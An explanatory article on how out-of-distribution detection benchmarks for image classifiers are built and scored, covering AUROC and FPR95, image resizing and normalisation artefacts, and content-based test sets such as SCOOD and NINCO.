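# How out-of-distribution test sets are resized and normalised, and what this does to measured distribution shift

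## How an out-of-distribution test works and how its images are prepared

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine learning model comes from a different source than the model's training data. A model trained to tell dogs from cars will still label a chest X-ray "dog" or "car", and may do so with high confidence. Researchers therefore test whether the model, or a rule built on top of it, can detect such inputs. They usually take a model trained on one image dataset and run it on images from another. The second dataset rarely has the right format, so they first resize its images and rescale their pixel values, which can change the result of the test.

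### The test

The test still has the form that Hendrycks and Gimpel gave it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with introducing the name "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD test sets.

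An out-of-distribution (OOD) test starts with a neural network classifier whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) have been fitted to labelled images. For each image, the network returns one probability per class, and the probabilities add up to 1. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training set, and the tester keeps some of them out of training. OOD data come from a different source. An OOD detector gives each image a score and flags the image as OOD when the score passes a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the highest class probability as the score and treats lower values as signs of a more unusual image. The tester runs the detector on the unseen ID images and the OOD images and reports how well the scores separate the two groups.

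The test compares probabilities between the groups, because a probability on its own is a poor guide. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually got an even higher value, so the detector still ranked noise and digits correctly in about 90% of pairs.

### Two kinds of shift

Datasets can differ in what their images show or in how the images look. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a widely used survey, calls the first semantic shift and the second covariate shift. Semantic shift means that new classes appear, while covariate shift means that the classes stay the same but the camera, blur, compression or style changes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs without a change in the distribution of labels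 given an input.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes and illustrates them with driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no class for bicycles. Familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, and a warning is useful there too because the system will probably perform worse.

Whether a difference between images is semantic or covariate depends on what counts as a class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) models an image as the product of semantic features, which determine its label, and covariate features, which do not. One difficulty it reports is that beaches and snow are background in many datasets but labels in ImageNet-21K, a very large photo collection. Most pairs of real datasets differ in both kinds of features. Images of house numbers,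 for example, differ from photographs of animals in content, but they were also taken with different cameras and collected in a different way.

Researchers disagree on whether a detector should react to covariate shift, and the standard benchmark setting does not address this. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large public benchmark, adds a "full-spectrum" setting in which the detector should flag only new classes and accept familiar ones, even if the images are in an unfamiliar style or slightly corrupted. Most detectors do much worse in this setting than in the standard one.

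### AUROC and FPR95, worked by hand

The most common summary measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID image. A value of 0.5 (50%) is chance and 1 (100%) is perfect separation.

Suppose the score is 1 minus the top class probability, so that higher means more unusual, and suppose the detector returns these values:

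| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 |
| Five OOD images | 0.08, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 |

There are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one OOD and one ID image. The OOD image at 0.08 scores higher than two ID images (0.02 and 0.05). Those at 0.30 and 0.40 each score higher than four, and those at 0.55 and 0.70 each score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 2 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 20 pairs, and the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80. A tied pair would count as one half.

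The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the last OOD image scored 0.99 instead of 0.70, the AUROC would stay at 0.80. As Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, the tester can label either group "positive" without changing the result, provided the scores are negated when the labels are swapped.

FPR95 looks at a single threshold. The tester sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images, then counts the share of OOD images that slip through. Lower is better. Take twenty ID scores, so that 95% is nineteen images:

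0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.42, 0.66

A threshold of 0.42 accepts the first nineteen ID images. It also accepts three of the five OOD images above, those at 0.08, 0.30 and 0.40, so FPR95 is 60%. If the nineteenth ID image scored 0.36 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.36, the OOD image at 0.40 would be rejected, and FPR95 would fall to 40%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.83 to 0.84. Real test sets have thousands of images, so FPR95 changes in smaller steps, but it still depends on the few most unusual ID images.

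The two measures can therefore rank test sets differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, ran the top-probability detector on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. On shrunken scene photographs, the detector had an AUROC of 70.6% and an FPR95 of 83.3%. On random noise, its AUROC was better, at 81.8%, but its FPR95 was worse, at 95.4%. Most ID images had a higher top probability than the noise, but nearly all the noise images scored above the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, which set the FPR95 threshold.

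Papers define FPR95 in two ways, so a reader should check the definition before comparing values across papers. Liang and colleagues count OOD images wrongly accepted, and so does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *MorphSNN* (2026) counts ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. On the lists above, catching 95% of five OOD images means catching all five, which also flags eleven of the twenty ID images, so this second definition gives 55% where the first gives 60%. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, report the second quantity as FNR@95 and mention that earlier work called it FPR@95. Unless noted otherwise, FPR95 means the share of OOD images accepted.

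### The datasets that recur

Most of these tests draw on the same small group of public datasets, and a dataset that is in-distribution in one experiment is often out-of-distribution in another.

| Dataset | What it shows | Size and format in OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dog and automobile | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32×32 pixels |
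| CIFAR-100 | The same format with 100 finer classes, none shared with CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, 32×32 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers | 73,257 training and 26,032 test images, 32×32 |
| LSUN | Ten kinds of scene | 10,000 test images, often cropped or shrunk to 32×32 |
| TinyImageNet | A 200-class subset of ImageNet | 10,000 test images, often cropped or shrunk to 32×32 |
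| iSUN | Scenes from the larger SUN collection | 8,925 images, often shrunk to 32×32 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | 19,962 test images, often shrunk to 32×32 |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 5,160 images |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 varied classes | 1.2 million training and 50,000 validation images |

### One photograph on its way into the network

Take a colour photograph of 256×256 pixels, stored as a compressed file, and a network trained on CIFAR-10. The photograph goes through six steps.

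1. Decode the file. Software unpacks it into a grid of pixels with three whole numbers each, for red, green and blue, between 0 and 255. That makes 196,608 numbers.
2. Resize. The network expects 32×32, so each side shrinks by a factor of eight and each new pixel stands for a block of 64 old ones. The interpolation rule computes the new value. One rule copies a single old pixel; another averages the whole block. Shrinking without smoothing first produces aliasing, which is false jagged or noisy detail.
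3. Crop. A square photograph needs no cropping at this point. One of 384×256 would have come out of the previous step at 48×32 and would now lose eight columns on each side.
4. Scale to the range 0–1. Each number is divided by 255, so 128 becomes 0.502.
5. Normalise. The software subtracts the mean of the training set for that colour and divides by the training set's standard deviation, a measure of spread. With a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the value 0.502 becomes about 0.05. These training constants stay the same whichever dataset the image comes from.
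6. Feed the network. It receives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers.

Steps 2 to 5 together are standardisation, which brings every test set to the training set's image size and numerical scale. The details depend on the network. A common recipe for ImageNet networks resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224×224 pixels, so the same photograph would not be shrunk and would lose only a 16-pixel border.

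Some networks only accept images of one size. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier has separate weights for each input pixel, so it would have no weights for the extra pixels in a larger image. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, can often accept other sizes. But their filters learned patterns at one scale, and they respond quite differently to an animal that spans 256 pixels if it spanned 32 in training. Software also processes images in batches, stacking them into one block of numbers, which requires every image in a batch to have the same height and width.

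The numerical scale matters because training fitted the weights to inputs in a particular range. In the example above, normalised values run from about −2 to 2. Raw pixel values go up to 255, more than a hundred times the largest value used in training, and the network's output on them would be largely meaningless.

Test code usually prepares the images in a single routine. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet example loads the pretrained network's own preprocessing and passes it to the evaluator. Papers have often described this step only briefly. Hendrycks and Gimpel say only that "images are resized when necessary" in their vision experiments. Liang and colleagues specify whether they cropped or shrank each dataset, but not which interpolation method they used.

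Images put through the same routine can still have different processing histories, meaning the sequence of resizing, cropping and compression applied to them. A CIFAR-10 test image is already 32×32, so step 2 leaves it unchanged, but the same step reduces a 256×256 scene photograph to one pixel for every 64 in the original.

### Distance between datasets and success of a detector

The AUROC measures how well one detector, on one trained network, tells the two datasets apart. It does not measure the distance between them, so an AUROC of 95% does not necessarily mean that they are far apart, or one of 60% that they are close.

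The distance between two datasets can be measured without any detector. Liang and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a similarity k between two images x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the pixel-by-pixel distance and σ sets the scale, so k is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two. If both sets come from the same source, the terms cancel.

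This distance is 0.12 between CIFAR-100 and LSUN shrunk to 32×32. On the same images and with the same trained network, the top-probability detector reached an AUROC of 70.6%, and ODIN, the detector Liang and colleagues proposed, reached 91.5%.

The score also depends on which of the two datasets the network learned, whereas a distance such as MMD is the same in both directions. The top-probability detector scored 89.0% when the network had learned CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was the OOD set, and 76.1% the other way round. Liang and colleagues suspect that classifier accuracy explains the gap, since their classifier was right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 77% on CIFAR-100. When Tajwar and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 training data to a tenth, the AUROC against SVHN dropped from 95.0% to 60.5%.

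They also built a case where the two quantities diverge completely. Two clusters of ID points lie on a plane, and a cluster of OOD points lies far from both, on the far side of one of them. A simple classifier grows more confident the further a point is from the boundary between its classes, so it is most confident about the OOD points, and its AUROC is 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point gets 100% on the same data.

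Benchmarks show a milder form of this. When CIFAR-10 is tested against the OOD sets most similar to it, Zhang and colleagues report AUROCs from 53.7% to 90.6% for detectors that don't change the trained classifier, and up to 94.8% for methods that change how the classifier is trained.

The wording in the literature adds to the confusion. *MorphSNN* introduces the AUROC as a measure of the detector's ability, then says that a higher value means better "separability between the two distributions". *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) also describes it as the separability between ID and OOD scans. Zhang and colleagues go further with ImageNet. Because its thousand classes are too varied to sort OOD sets by meaning, they label a set "near" or "far" by how hard detectors found it.

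There is some sense in this, because Liang and colleagues found that detection was generally harder where the MMD was smaller. A high AUROC on large test sets is good evidence that the prepared images differ in some way, whereas a value near 50% may only mean that this detector missed the difference. Neither value identifies the difference, which may lie in the images' content or in their preparation.

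How the images are prepared also affects the distance. The LSUN photographs are 0.12 from CIFAR-100 when shrunk, but 0.43 away when the tester cuts 32×32 patches out of them instead. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a shrunken photograph keeps the layout of the whole scene and so resembles a CIFAR image more closely than a patch, which holds only local detail.

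## The case for putting every test set through the training pipeline

The distance between LSUN and CIFAR-100 depends on whether the tester crops or shrinks the LSUN photographs, so papers need a common rule for preparing test images. The usual rule, standardisation, is to put every test set through the same pipeline as the training images.

### Reasons for a single pipeline

A network gives meaningful output only for inputs in its training format, so researchers resize images of other sizes, as in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021). Even if a network accepted LSUN photographs at their original size, a high AUROC would mean little, because image width alone could perfectly separate them from the in-distribution images.

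The rule also matches how people would use such a system. An application built on a CIFAR-10 network preprocesses every incoming photograph in the same way. It cannot use a gentler resize or different normalisation constants for unfamiliar images, because they have not yet been identified. If the resize hides or adds a difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, it does so in the application too, and a realistic test should include that effect. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, reasoned in the same way about thresholds. They pooled five OOD image sets and used one threshold for all of them, which they considered closest to how a detector would be used in practice.

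A shared pipeline also makes results comparable across papers. Liang and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 on two versions of LSUN. The top-probability detector had an AUROC of 83.7% on patches cropped from the photographs and 70.6% on shrunken photographs. That 13.1-point difference is as large as the gain from replacing the detector with ODIN on the patches. If one paper used patches and another used shrunken photographs, a reader could easily mistake the difference in preparation for a better detector.

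Without a fixed pipeline, authors could also pick whichever preparation suits their detector on each test set. Liang and colleagues did something similar with ODIN's two adjustable settings, a temperature that flattens the class probabilities and the size of a small change made to each image before scoring. For each OOD test set, they chose from 210 combinations of these settings using 1,000 images held out from that set. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless warn that tuning on test data risks overoptimistic results, and OpenOOD tunes on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets.

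Some evidence suggests that the tuning mattered. PyTorch-OOD's *ODIN*, a worked example from a public code library, runs ODIN with one setting for all test sets. On the LSUN patches, with a network trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN gained 1.3 points over the top-probability detector (86.9% against 85.6%). Liang and colleagues reported a gain of 11.7 points on each of two networks of the same general type. The trained weights differ too, so tuning may explain only part of the gap. Choosing an interpolation rule separately for each test set would be another form of this tuning.

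### From ODIN's downloads to a standard

The prepared test sets that later papers most visibly reused come from the ODIN paper. Liang and colleagues made two sets from the TinyImageNet test images, one by cutting a random 32×32 patch out of each image and one by shrinking the whole image to 32×32. They did the same with the LSUN test photographs, but only shrank the iSUN images. TinyImageNet images measure 64×64 pixels, according to PyTorch-OOD's *Datasets*, so a patch covers a quarter of the picture, compared with one sixty-fourth of a 256×256 scene.

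They then put the finished images online. The code's original instructions from June 2017, which survive in Ecosyste.ms' *odin-pytorch*, link to five downloadable archives. Anyone with a new detector could run it on exactly the same images without downloading the much larger LSUN collection or writing resizing code. DeVries and Taylor used the same sets early in 2018 and referred readers to the ODIN project page for most of them.

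Code libraries also distribute the files. *PyTorch-OOD* (Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier) lists the TinyImageNet and LSUN versions in its library as the images from the papers on three detectors, ODIN, Mahalanobis and Energy. Another library, detectors, downloads both LSUN archives from the same addresses as the 2017 instructions. It also compares each file with a stored checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, so its users can be confident that they have the same images. *Dataset Card for iSUN for OOD Detection* (Dadalto) credits the OOD version of iSUN to Liang, Li and Srikant.

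Sets with these names still appear in new work. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, January 2026) reports results on LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize and iSUN for networks trained on CIFAR. It follows OpenOOD and adds datasets from earlier influential papers. For LSUN and iSUN, it cites the papers that introduced the original photographs, so it is unclear who made the 32×32 versions. The files are probably the same as ODIN's, since the names match, but a newly made set could have the same name. Comparing checksums would show whether the files are identical.

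### Which code shrank the images

Nobody appears to have documented the resizing code. The ODIN paper does not describe it, and the 2017 instructions link to the finished archives without providing a script. According to Ecosyste.ms' *odin*, the project's later official repository is now archived.

*CSI* (2020) reports artificial noise in the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet files and attributes it to "broken image operations". *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) narrows down the cause by shrinking the original LSUN photographs with Pillow, a common image library, under several interpolation rules and comparing results on these copies with those on ODIN's version. Results with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies one old pixel for each new one, came closest.

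This makes nearest-neighbour interpolation a reasonable guess, but other code could have left similar noise. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, 2022) found that image libraries produce very different results from the same input, with severe aliasing under the default settings of OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch. When each side shrinks by a factor of eight, nearest-neighbour interpolation uses one of every 64 original pixels. Bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, uses at most four of the 64 if the software does not smooth the image first.

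When Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2015) built *LSUN*, they resized all the images to 256 pixels on the shorter side and saved them as JPEG files at quality 75. A photograph in ODIN's shrunken LSUN set has therefore probably been resized twice, with lossy compression in between.

*CSI* introduced two replacement test sets, LSUN (FIX) and ImageNet (FIX), made with the standard resize function of torchvision, PyTorch's image library. LSUN (FIX) contains 1,000 photographs from each of ten classes in LSUN's training set, whereas Liang and colleagues had used the test set. Scores on the old and new LSUN versions can therefore differ because of the choice of photographs as well as the resize.

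### What OpenOOD and PyTorch-OOD fix

Zhang and colleagues developed OpenOOD partly because papers used inconsistent datasets and faulty evaluation practices. It makes evaluation more consistent mainly by fixing the list of images. For a CIFAR-10 network, the tester uses 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images as ID data and six OOD sets: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Textures, SVHN, MNIST and Places365. The developers removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. They left out ODIN's shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets because they judged that obvious artifacts make detection trivial.

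The written protocol specifies the network, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of training runs, but gives less detail on how to prepare the images. The CIFAR configuration is for 32×32 images, and the protocol omits the crop, the interpolation rule and the training constants. Researchers who rebuild the benchmark from the description, rather than running the supplied code unchanged, have to choose these themselves. The ImageNet example uses each pretrained network's own preprocessing, so two networks in the same comparison may receive differently resized versions of the same OOD photograph.

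Kirchheim and colleagues aim to remove differences that arise when each group writes its own implementation. They recommend using stored corrupted images rather than applying corruptions during the test, because stored files are easier to reproduce. In the library's ODIN example, the user loads a pretrained network together with its image transform, and the benchmark applies that transform to every test set, so the image size and normalisation constants match the network.

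Users who load a dataset on its own get less guidance. PyTorch-OOD applies no transform by default, so they choose the size, crop, interpolation and normalisation constants. These choices matter even for the synthetic noise sets. The noise images are 224×224 pixels by default, so a user with a CIFAR network who keeps that size has to shrink them by a factor of seven. Two users could do this differently and both report a result on "Gaussian noise". Averaging each block of 7×7 pixels cuts the spread of the noise to about a seventh and leaves a faintly speckled grey image, while copying one pixel per block keeps the noise at full strength.

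### What the convention assumes

Standardisation gives all images the same format. The tester also has to make five assumptions to interpret the resulting AUROC as a measure of how well a detector detects a change in the data.

1. **Resizing removes only size.** A person can still recognise a bedroom in a thumbnail, and the layout of the scene survives. It seems reasonable to treat the small version as the same picture with less detail.
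2. **The ID images went through an equivalent reduction.** CIFAR images also began as larger pictures from the web. Once both datasets consist of 32×32 images, it is natural to suppose that they lost detail in much the same way.
3. **Objects keep a comparable scale.** Photographers tend to frame a subject so that it fills a good part of the picture. Shrinking the whole picture preserves that proportion, so a dog that takes up half the frame still does so at 32×32.
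4. **The training constants are only a change of units.** Anyone can undo normalisation by multiplying by the standard deviation and adding the mean, much as one converts Fahrenheit back to Celsius. The step erases no difference between images.
5. **The remaining difference is the one the test is meant to measure.** Laboratories prepare two samples in the same way so that any difference in the result comes from the samples. A common image pipeline appears to offer the same safeguard.

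Normalisation can be undone, but the network may still respond better to some ranges of inputs than to others. Whether the other assumptions hold depends on the images. In the tests with Pillow, detector scores varied widely with the interpolation rule, which casts doubt on the assumption that resizing removes only differences in size. Whether the remaining difference is the right one to measure depends on the purpose of the test. For example, a tester interested only in new classes would not want a detector to react to a change of camera.

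### How far the deployment argument reaches

The deployment argument does not need most of these assumptions. If an application's resize adds aliasing to large photographs, the test should include that aliasing, because the detector's inputs will contain it in use. This justifies applying the model's final resize to the test images, provided that in-distribution images also reach that step in the form they would have in the application.

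Tests on ImageNet networks are fairly realistic, because the ID and OOD photographs both enter as ordinary image files and the same routine shrinks them. CIFAR tests are less realistic. Users of an application would upload large photographs of dogs as well as of bedrooms, and the software would shrink both. In the test, the dogs come from CIFAR-10 and are already 32×32, so the software resizes only the bedrooms.

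The argument does not apply to images that were already resized when they were saved in the benchmark's files. The table compares three images as they are prepared for a CIFAR-10 network.

| Image | Processing before it reaches the model's pipeline | Effect of the model's own resize |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test image | Reduced to 32×32 when the dataset was built | None |
| LSUN photograph from ODIN's shrunken set | Resized to 256 pixels and compressed, then shrunk to 32×32 with undocumented code | None |
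| Photograph uploaded to an application | Whatever the camera, phone or website did | Shrinks it to 32×32 |

The LSUN photograph was shrunk in 2017 or earlier, using code unrelated to the model under test. A high AUROC on the LSUN set means that the detector can pick out photographs processed that way. The same detector might do worse on the original photographs if the application's own software shrank them.

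Users sometimes upload images that have already been shrunk or compressed, such as thumbnails and screenshots, so a tester could reasonably include them. But users also upload thumbnails of familiar classes, such as dogs and cars, so a realistic test would also need ID images that had already been shrunk with the same range of software. In a test of CIFAR-10 against ODIN's shrunken LSUN set, every OOD image has been through an undocumented resize that no ID image is known to have been through.

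## The case for test sets that differ from the training data only in content

A high AUROC on ODIN's shrunken LSUN photographs could come from their content or from the way they were resized. Some researchers therefore want test sets that differ from the training data only in content.

### What a recogniser should flag

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argue from applications, such as a tool that identifies species from photographs that naturalists upload. The tool should request expert help when a species is missing from the training data, but not when a photograph comes from a different camera or is more compressed, because the animal is the same. They conclude that a recogniser should flag new kinds of object and be robust to changes in how images look.

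The usual benchmarks change both content and image statistics, and simple statistics can distinguish noise, scenes or house numbers from CIFAR-10's objects. TinyImageNet also shows objects, but it shares dogs, cats, frogs and birds with CIFAR-10. Scoring on it therefore penalises detectors that accept these animals as familiar and rewards those that have only learned incidental differences between the two datasets. Ahmed and Courville suspect that some of the reported progress comes from learning such differences.

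Later evidence supports using test sets that differ only in content. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) compared new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles. It split each collection into 100 groups by visual distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, using features from a separate network. At similar distances, recent detectors picked out the unfamiliar styles more easily than the new classes. On new classes alone, they improved very little on the top-probability detector. A detector can therefore do well on a test that mixes the two mainly because the images look different.

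What counts as content depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. The picture is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object recogniser should recognise the bed. If the odd setting made it less certain, it would be relying on a bias. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky add a case where the labels don't determine the answer. A network that has learned only "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual example of a familiar one.

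### Holding out one class

Ahmed and Courville mainly propose taking the OOD images from the training dataset itself. For CIFAR-10, the tester trains ten classifiers, each on nine of the classes, and checks whether each one flags images from the class it wasn't trained on. The held-out images come from the same collection as the others and were resized in the same way, so their preparation does little to distinguish them. Ahmed and Courville recommend the same test on STL-10, another set of ten object classes.

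They also propose five fine-grained tests built from groups of related ImageNet classes. The spider group, for example, contains six kinds, including the tarantula and the black widow. They dropped a beetle group after finding that its "leaf beetle" and "ladybug" labels overlapped.

Since they expect anomalies to be rare, they report average precision instead of AUROC. To compute it, they rank the images by score, with the most unusual first. At each OOD image, they calculate the share of OOD images among all those ranked so far, then average these shares. For the five ID and five OOD scores in the earlier AUROC example, the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/8, which average 0.84. If every ID score occurred ten times, the AUROC would stay at 0.80, but average precision would fall to 0.53. Random scores give an average precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test.

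| Test | Random scores | Top probability | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10.0% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| STL-10, 10 classes | 10.0% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| Dogs, 12 classes | 8.3% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| Cars, 10 classes | 10.0% | 21.5% | 22.5% |
| Snakes, 9 classes | 11.1% | 18.6% | 19.2% |
| Spiders, 6 classes | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fungi, 6 classes | 16.7% | 42.6% | 44.6% |

Detection is poor even though the CIFAR-10 classifiers label about 96% of familiar images correctly. The top-probability detector scores 49.1% on deer but only 14.1% on automobiles, perhaps because trucks remain in the training data. A simple model of pixel colours does well on most of ODIN's sets but averages 11.2% here, hardly better than chance.

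The design works only if the held-out class is absent from everything the detector learns from. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark in which training images from the "OOD" class were left in the data used to fit the detector. The detector then treats the class as in-distribution, which inverts the scores.

### Re-sorting existing datasets: SCOOD

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept the usual datasets but re-sorted their images by content. They objected to asking a detector to separate CIFAR cars from ImageNet cars. Their benchmark, SCOOD, defines "distribution" by the labels alone, p(y), rather than by images and labels together, p(x, y), so an ImageNet car counts as in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 network.

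They first moved whole classes, such as TinyImageNet's six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, to the in-distribution set for CIFAR-10. Then they searched the remaining classes for individual images that also showed an object from a CIFAR-10 class, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

| Source | Images | Moved to ID for CIFAR-10 | Moved to ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
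| LSUN | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

All images from Textures, SVHN and the other CIFAR dataset remained out-of-distribution. OpenOOD later removed almost the same numbers of TinyImageNet and Places365 images from its CIFAR-10 test instead of moving them to the in-distribution side.

Yang and colleagues also replaced nearest-neighbour interpolation with bilinear interpolation, which gives smoother images that look more like CIFAR's. They measured how the changes affected ODIN and two other detectors, Energy and MCD, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and TinyImageNet as OOD data. Energy combines the network's raw class scores, and MCD trains two classifiers to disagree on OOD images. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

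| TinyImageNet images | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, nearest-neighbour | 0.46 / 99.8 | 1.56 / 99.5 | 0.01 / 99.9 |
| Validation set, nearest-neighbour | 14.3 / 97.3 | 22.8 / 95.9 | 59.1 / 93.3 |
| Validation set, bilinear | 49.9 / 88.3 | 45.6 / 90.2 | 61.5 / 89.3 |
| The same, re-sorted by content | 55.0 / 88.8 | 50.6 / 90.4 | 68.6 / 88.9 |

The new interpolation rule accounts for 35.6 points of the rise in ODIN's FPR95, and re-sorting for only 5.1. The researchers switched to the validation set because its images have labels, and this also had a large effect, which they do not explain. MCD's results may have worsened most because, as they found, it overfits the OOD images it trains on. Part of the change could also come from image preparation, if the original test files were shrunk with different code from the validation images.

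Re-sorting raised ODIN's FPR95 while slightly improving its AUROC. This is probably because re-sorting removes familiar objects from the OOD set, which helps the ranking, but adds unusual-looking dogs and cats to the ID set. Those low-confidence images then lower the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images.

Source still distinguishes some of the images in SCOOD, although *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* describes content as the only real difference left. SVHN and Textures still come entirely from their own sources, and source remains a useful clue even for TinyImageNet. Suppose a detector could tell TinyImageNet from CIFAR perfectly but had no information about what the images show. The ID set now holds 10,000 CIFAR images and 1,207 from TinyImageNet. When compared with an OOD image from TinyImageNet, the detector would rank every CIFAR image correctly and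 the ID TinyImageNet images correctly half the time. Its AUROC would be about 95%, above all three detectors in the table. FPR95 would penalise it more, because to accept 95% of the ID images it would have to accept about 54% of the TinyImageNet images, both ID and OOD.

The benchmark is still in use. For example, *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a new training method on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 versions of the benchmark.

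### Familiar objects in OOD sets

The larger photographs used to test ImageNet networks have the same content problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. They found that 59.5% of the images from Places were in-distribution, as were 57.0% from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, and 53.4% from the easier part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The share was 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants.

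Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that the class overlaps with an ImageNet class, as "hayfield" does with "hay". The rest is incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in an image labelled "striped".

Contamination lowers measured separation because a good detector accepts the familiar objects and the test counts this as an error. It can also give the better model a lower score. For one photograph of a flying fox, a strong network recognised the oranges in the background and its detector accepted the image, while a weaker network had low confidence and its detector was scored as correct for rejecting it. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from the Species sample, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for the top-probability detector and by 33.2 for Mahalanobis, which measures distance from the training classes in the network's features.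 The contamination had also hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

*COSTARR* (2025) partly confirms the finding. It examined the Places images behind a performance gap between two methods and found clear overlap with ImageNet's training photographs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with a network's top five predictions on screen as a reminder of the ImageNet classes, and left out unclear cases.

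### How the two errors hide each other

Resizing artefacts raise the measured separation between ID and OOD images, while familiar objects in the OOD set lower it, so the two errors can cancel. Suppose a detector that judges only content would reach an AUROC of 80% on new objects, but one fifth of the OOD images show familiar ones. If the familiar objects score like ordinary ID images, the AUROC on them is 50%, and the measured AUROC is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. Now suppose resizing leaves a trace that makes every OOD image look more unusual and adds six points to the AUROC of both groups. The measured AUROC returns to 80%, and a tester can't detect either error from that figure. Removing only the familiar objects would give 86%, and correcting only the resizing would give 74%.

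In the original TinyImageNet test, the artefacts seem to have hidden the contamination completely. Yang and colleagues estimate that around 15% of the test images show CIFAR-10 classes. A detector that relied only on content could reach at most 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 50% = 92.5%, but ODIN reached 99.8%. To do so, it had to rank those contaminating images as more unusual than CIFAR images in at least 98% of comparisons. A near-perfect score on a contaminated test set therefore suggests that the detector is using something other than content.

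### Objections and replies

One objection is that held-out classes cover only a narrow range of novelty. Testing a detector trained on some dog breeds with images of another breed gives little evidence of how it would handle an X-ray. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) complain in *ICONIC-444* that the OOD images in the usual fine-grained datasets are either very close to the ID classes or very far from them, with little in between. Efforts to avoid ambiguity can narrow the range further. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky excluded every class under "organism" because the categories overlap in confusing ways, so their 31,807 test images include no new animal or plant classes.

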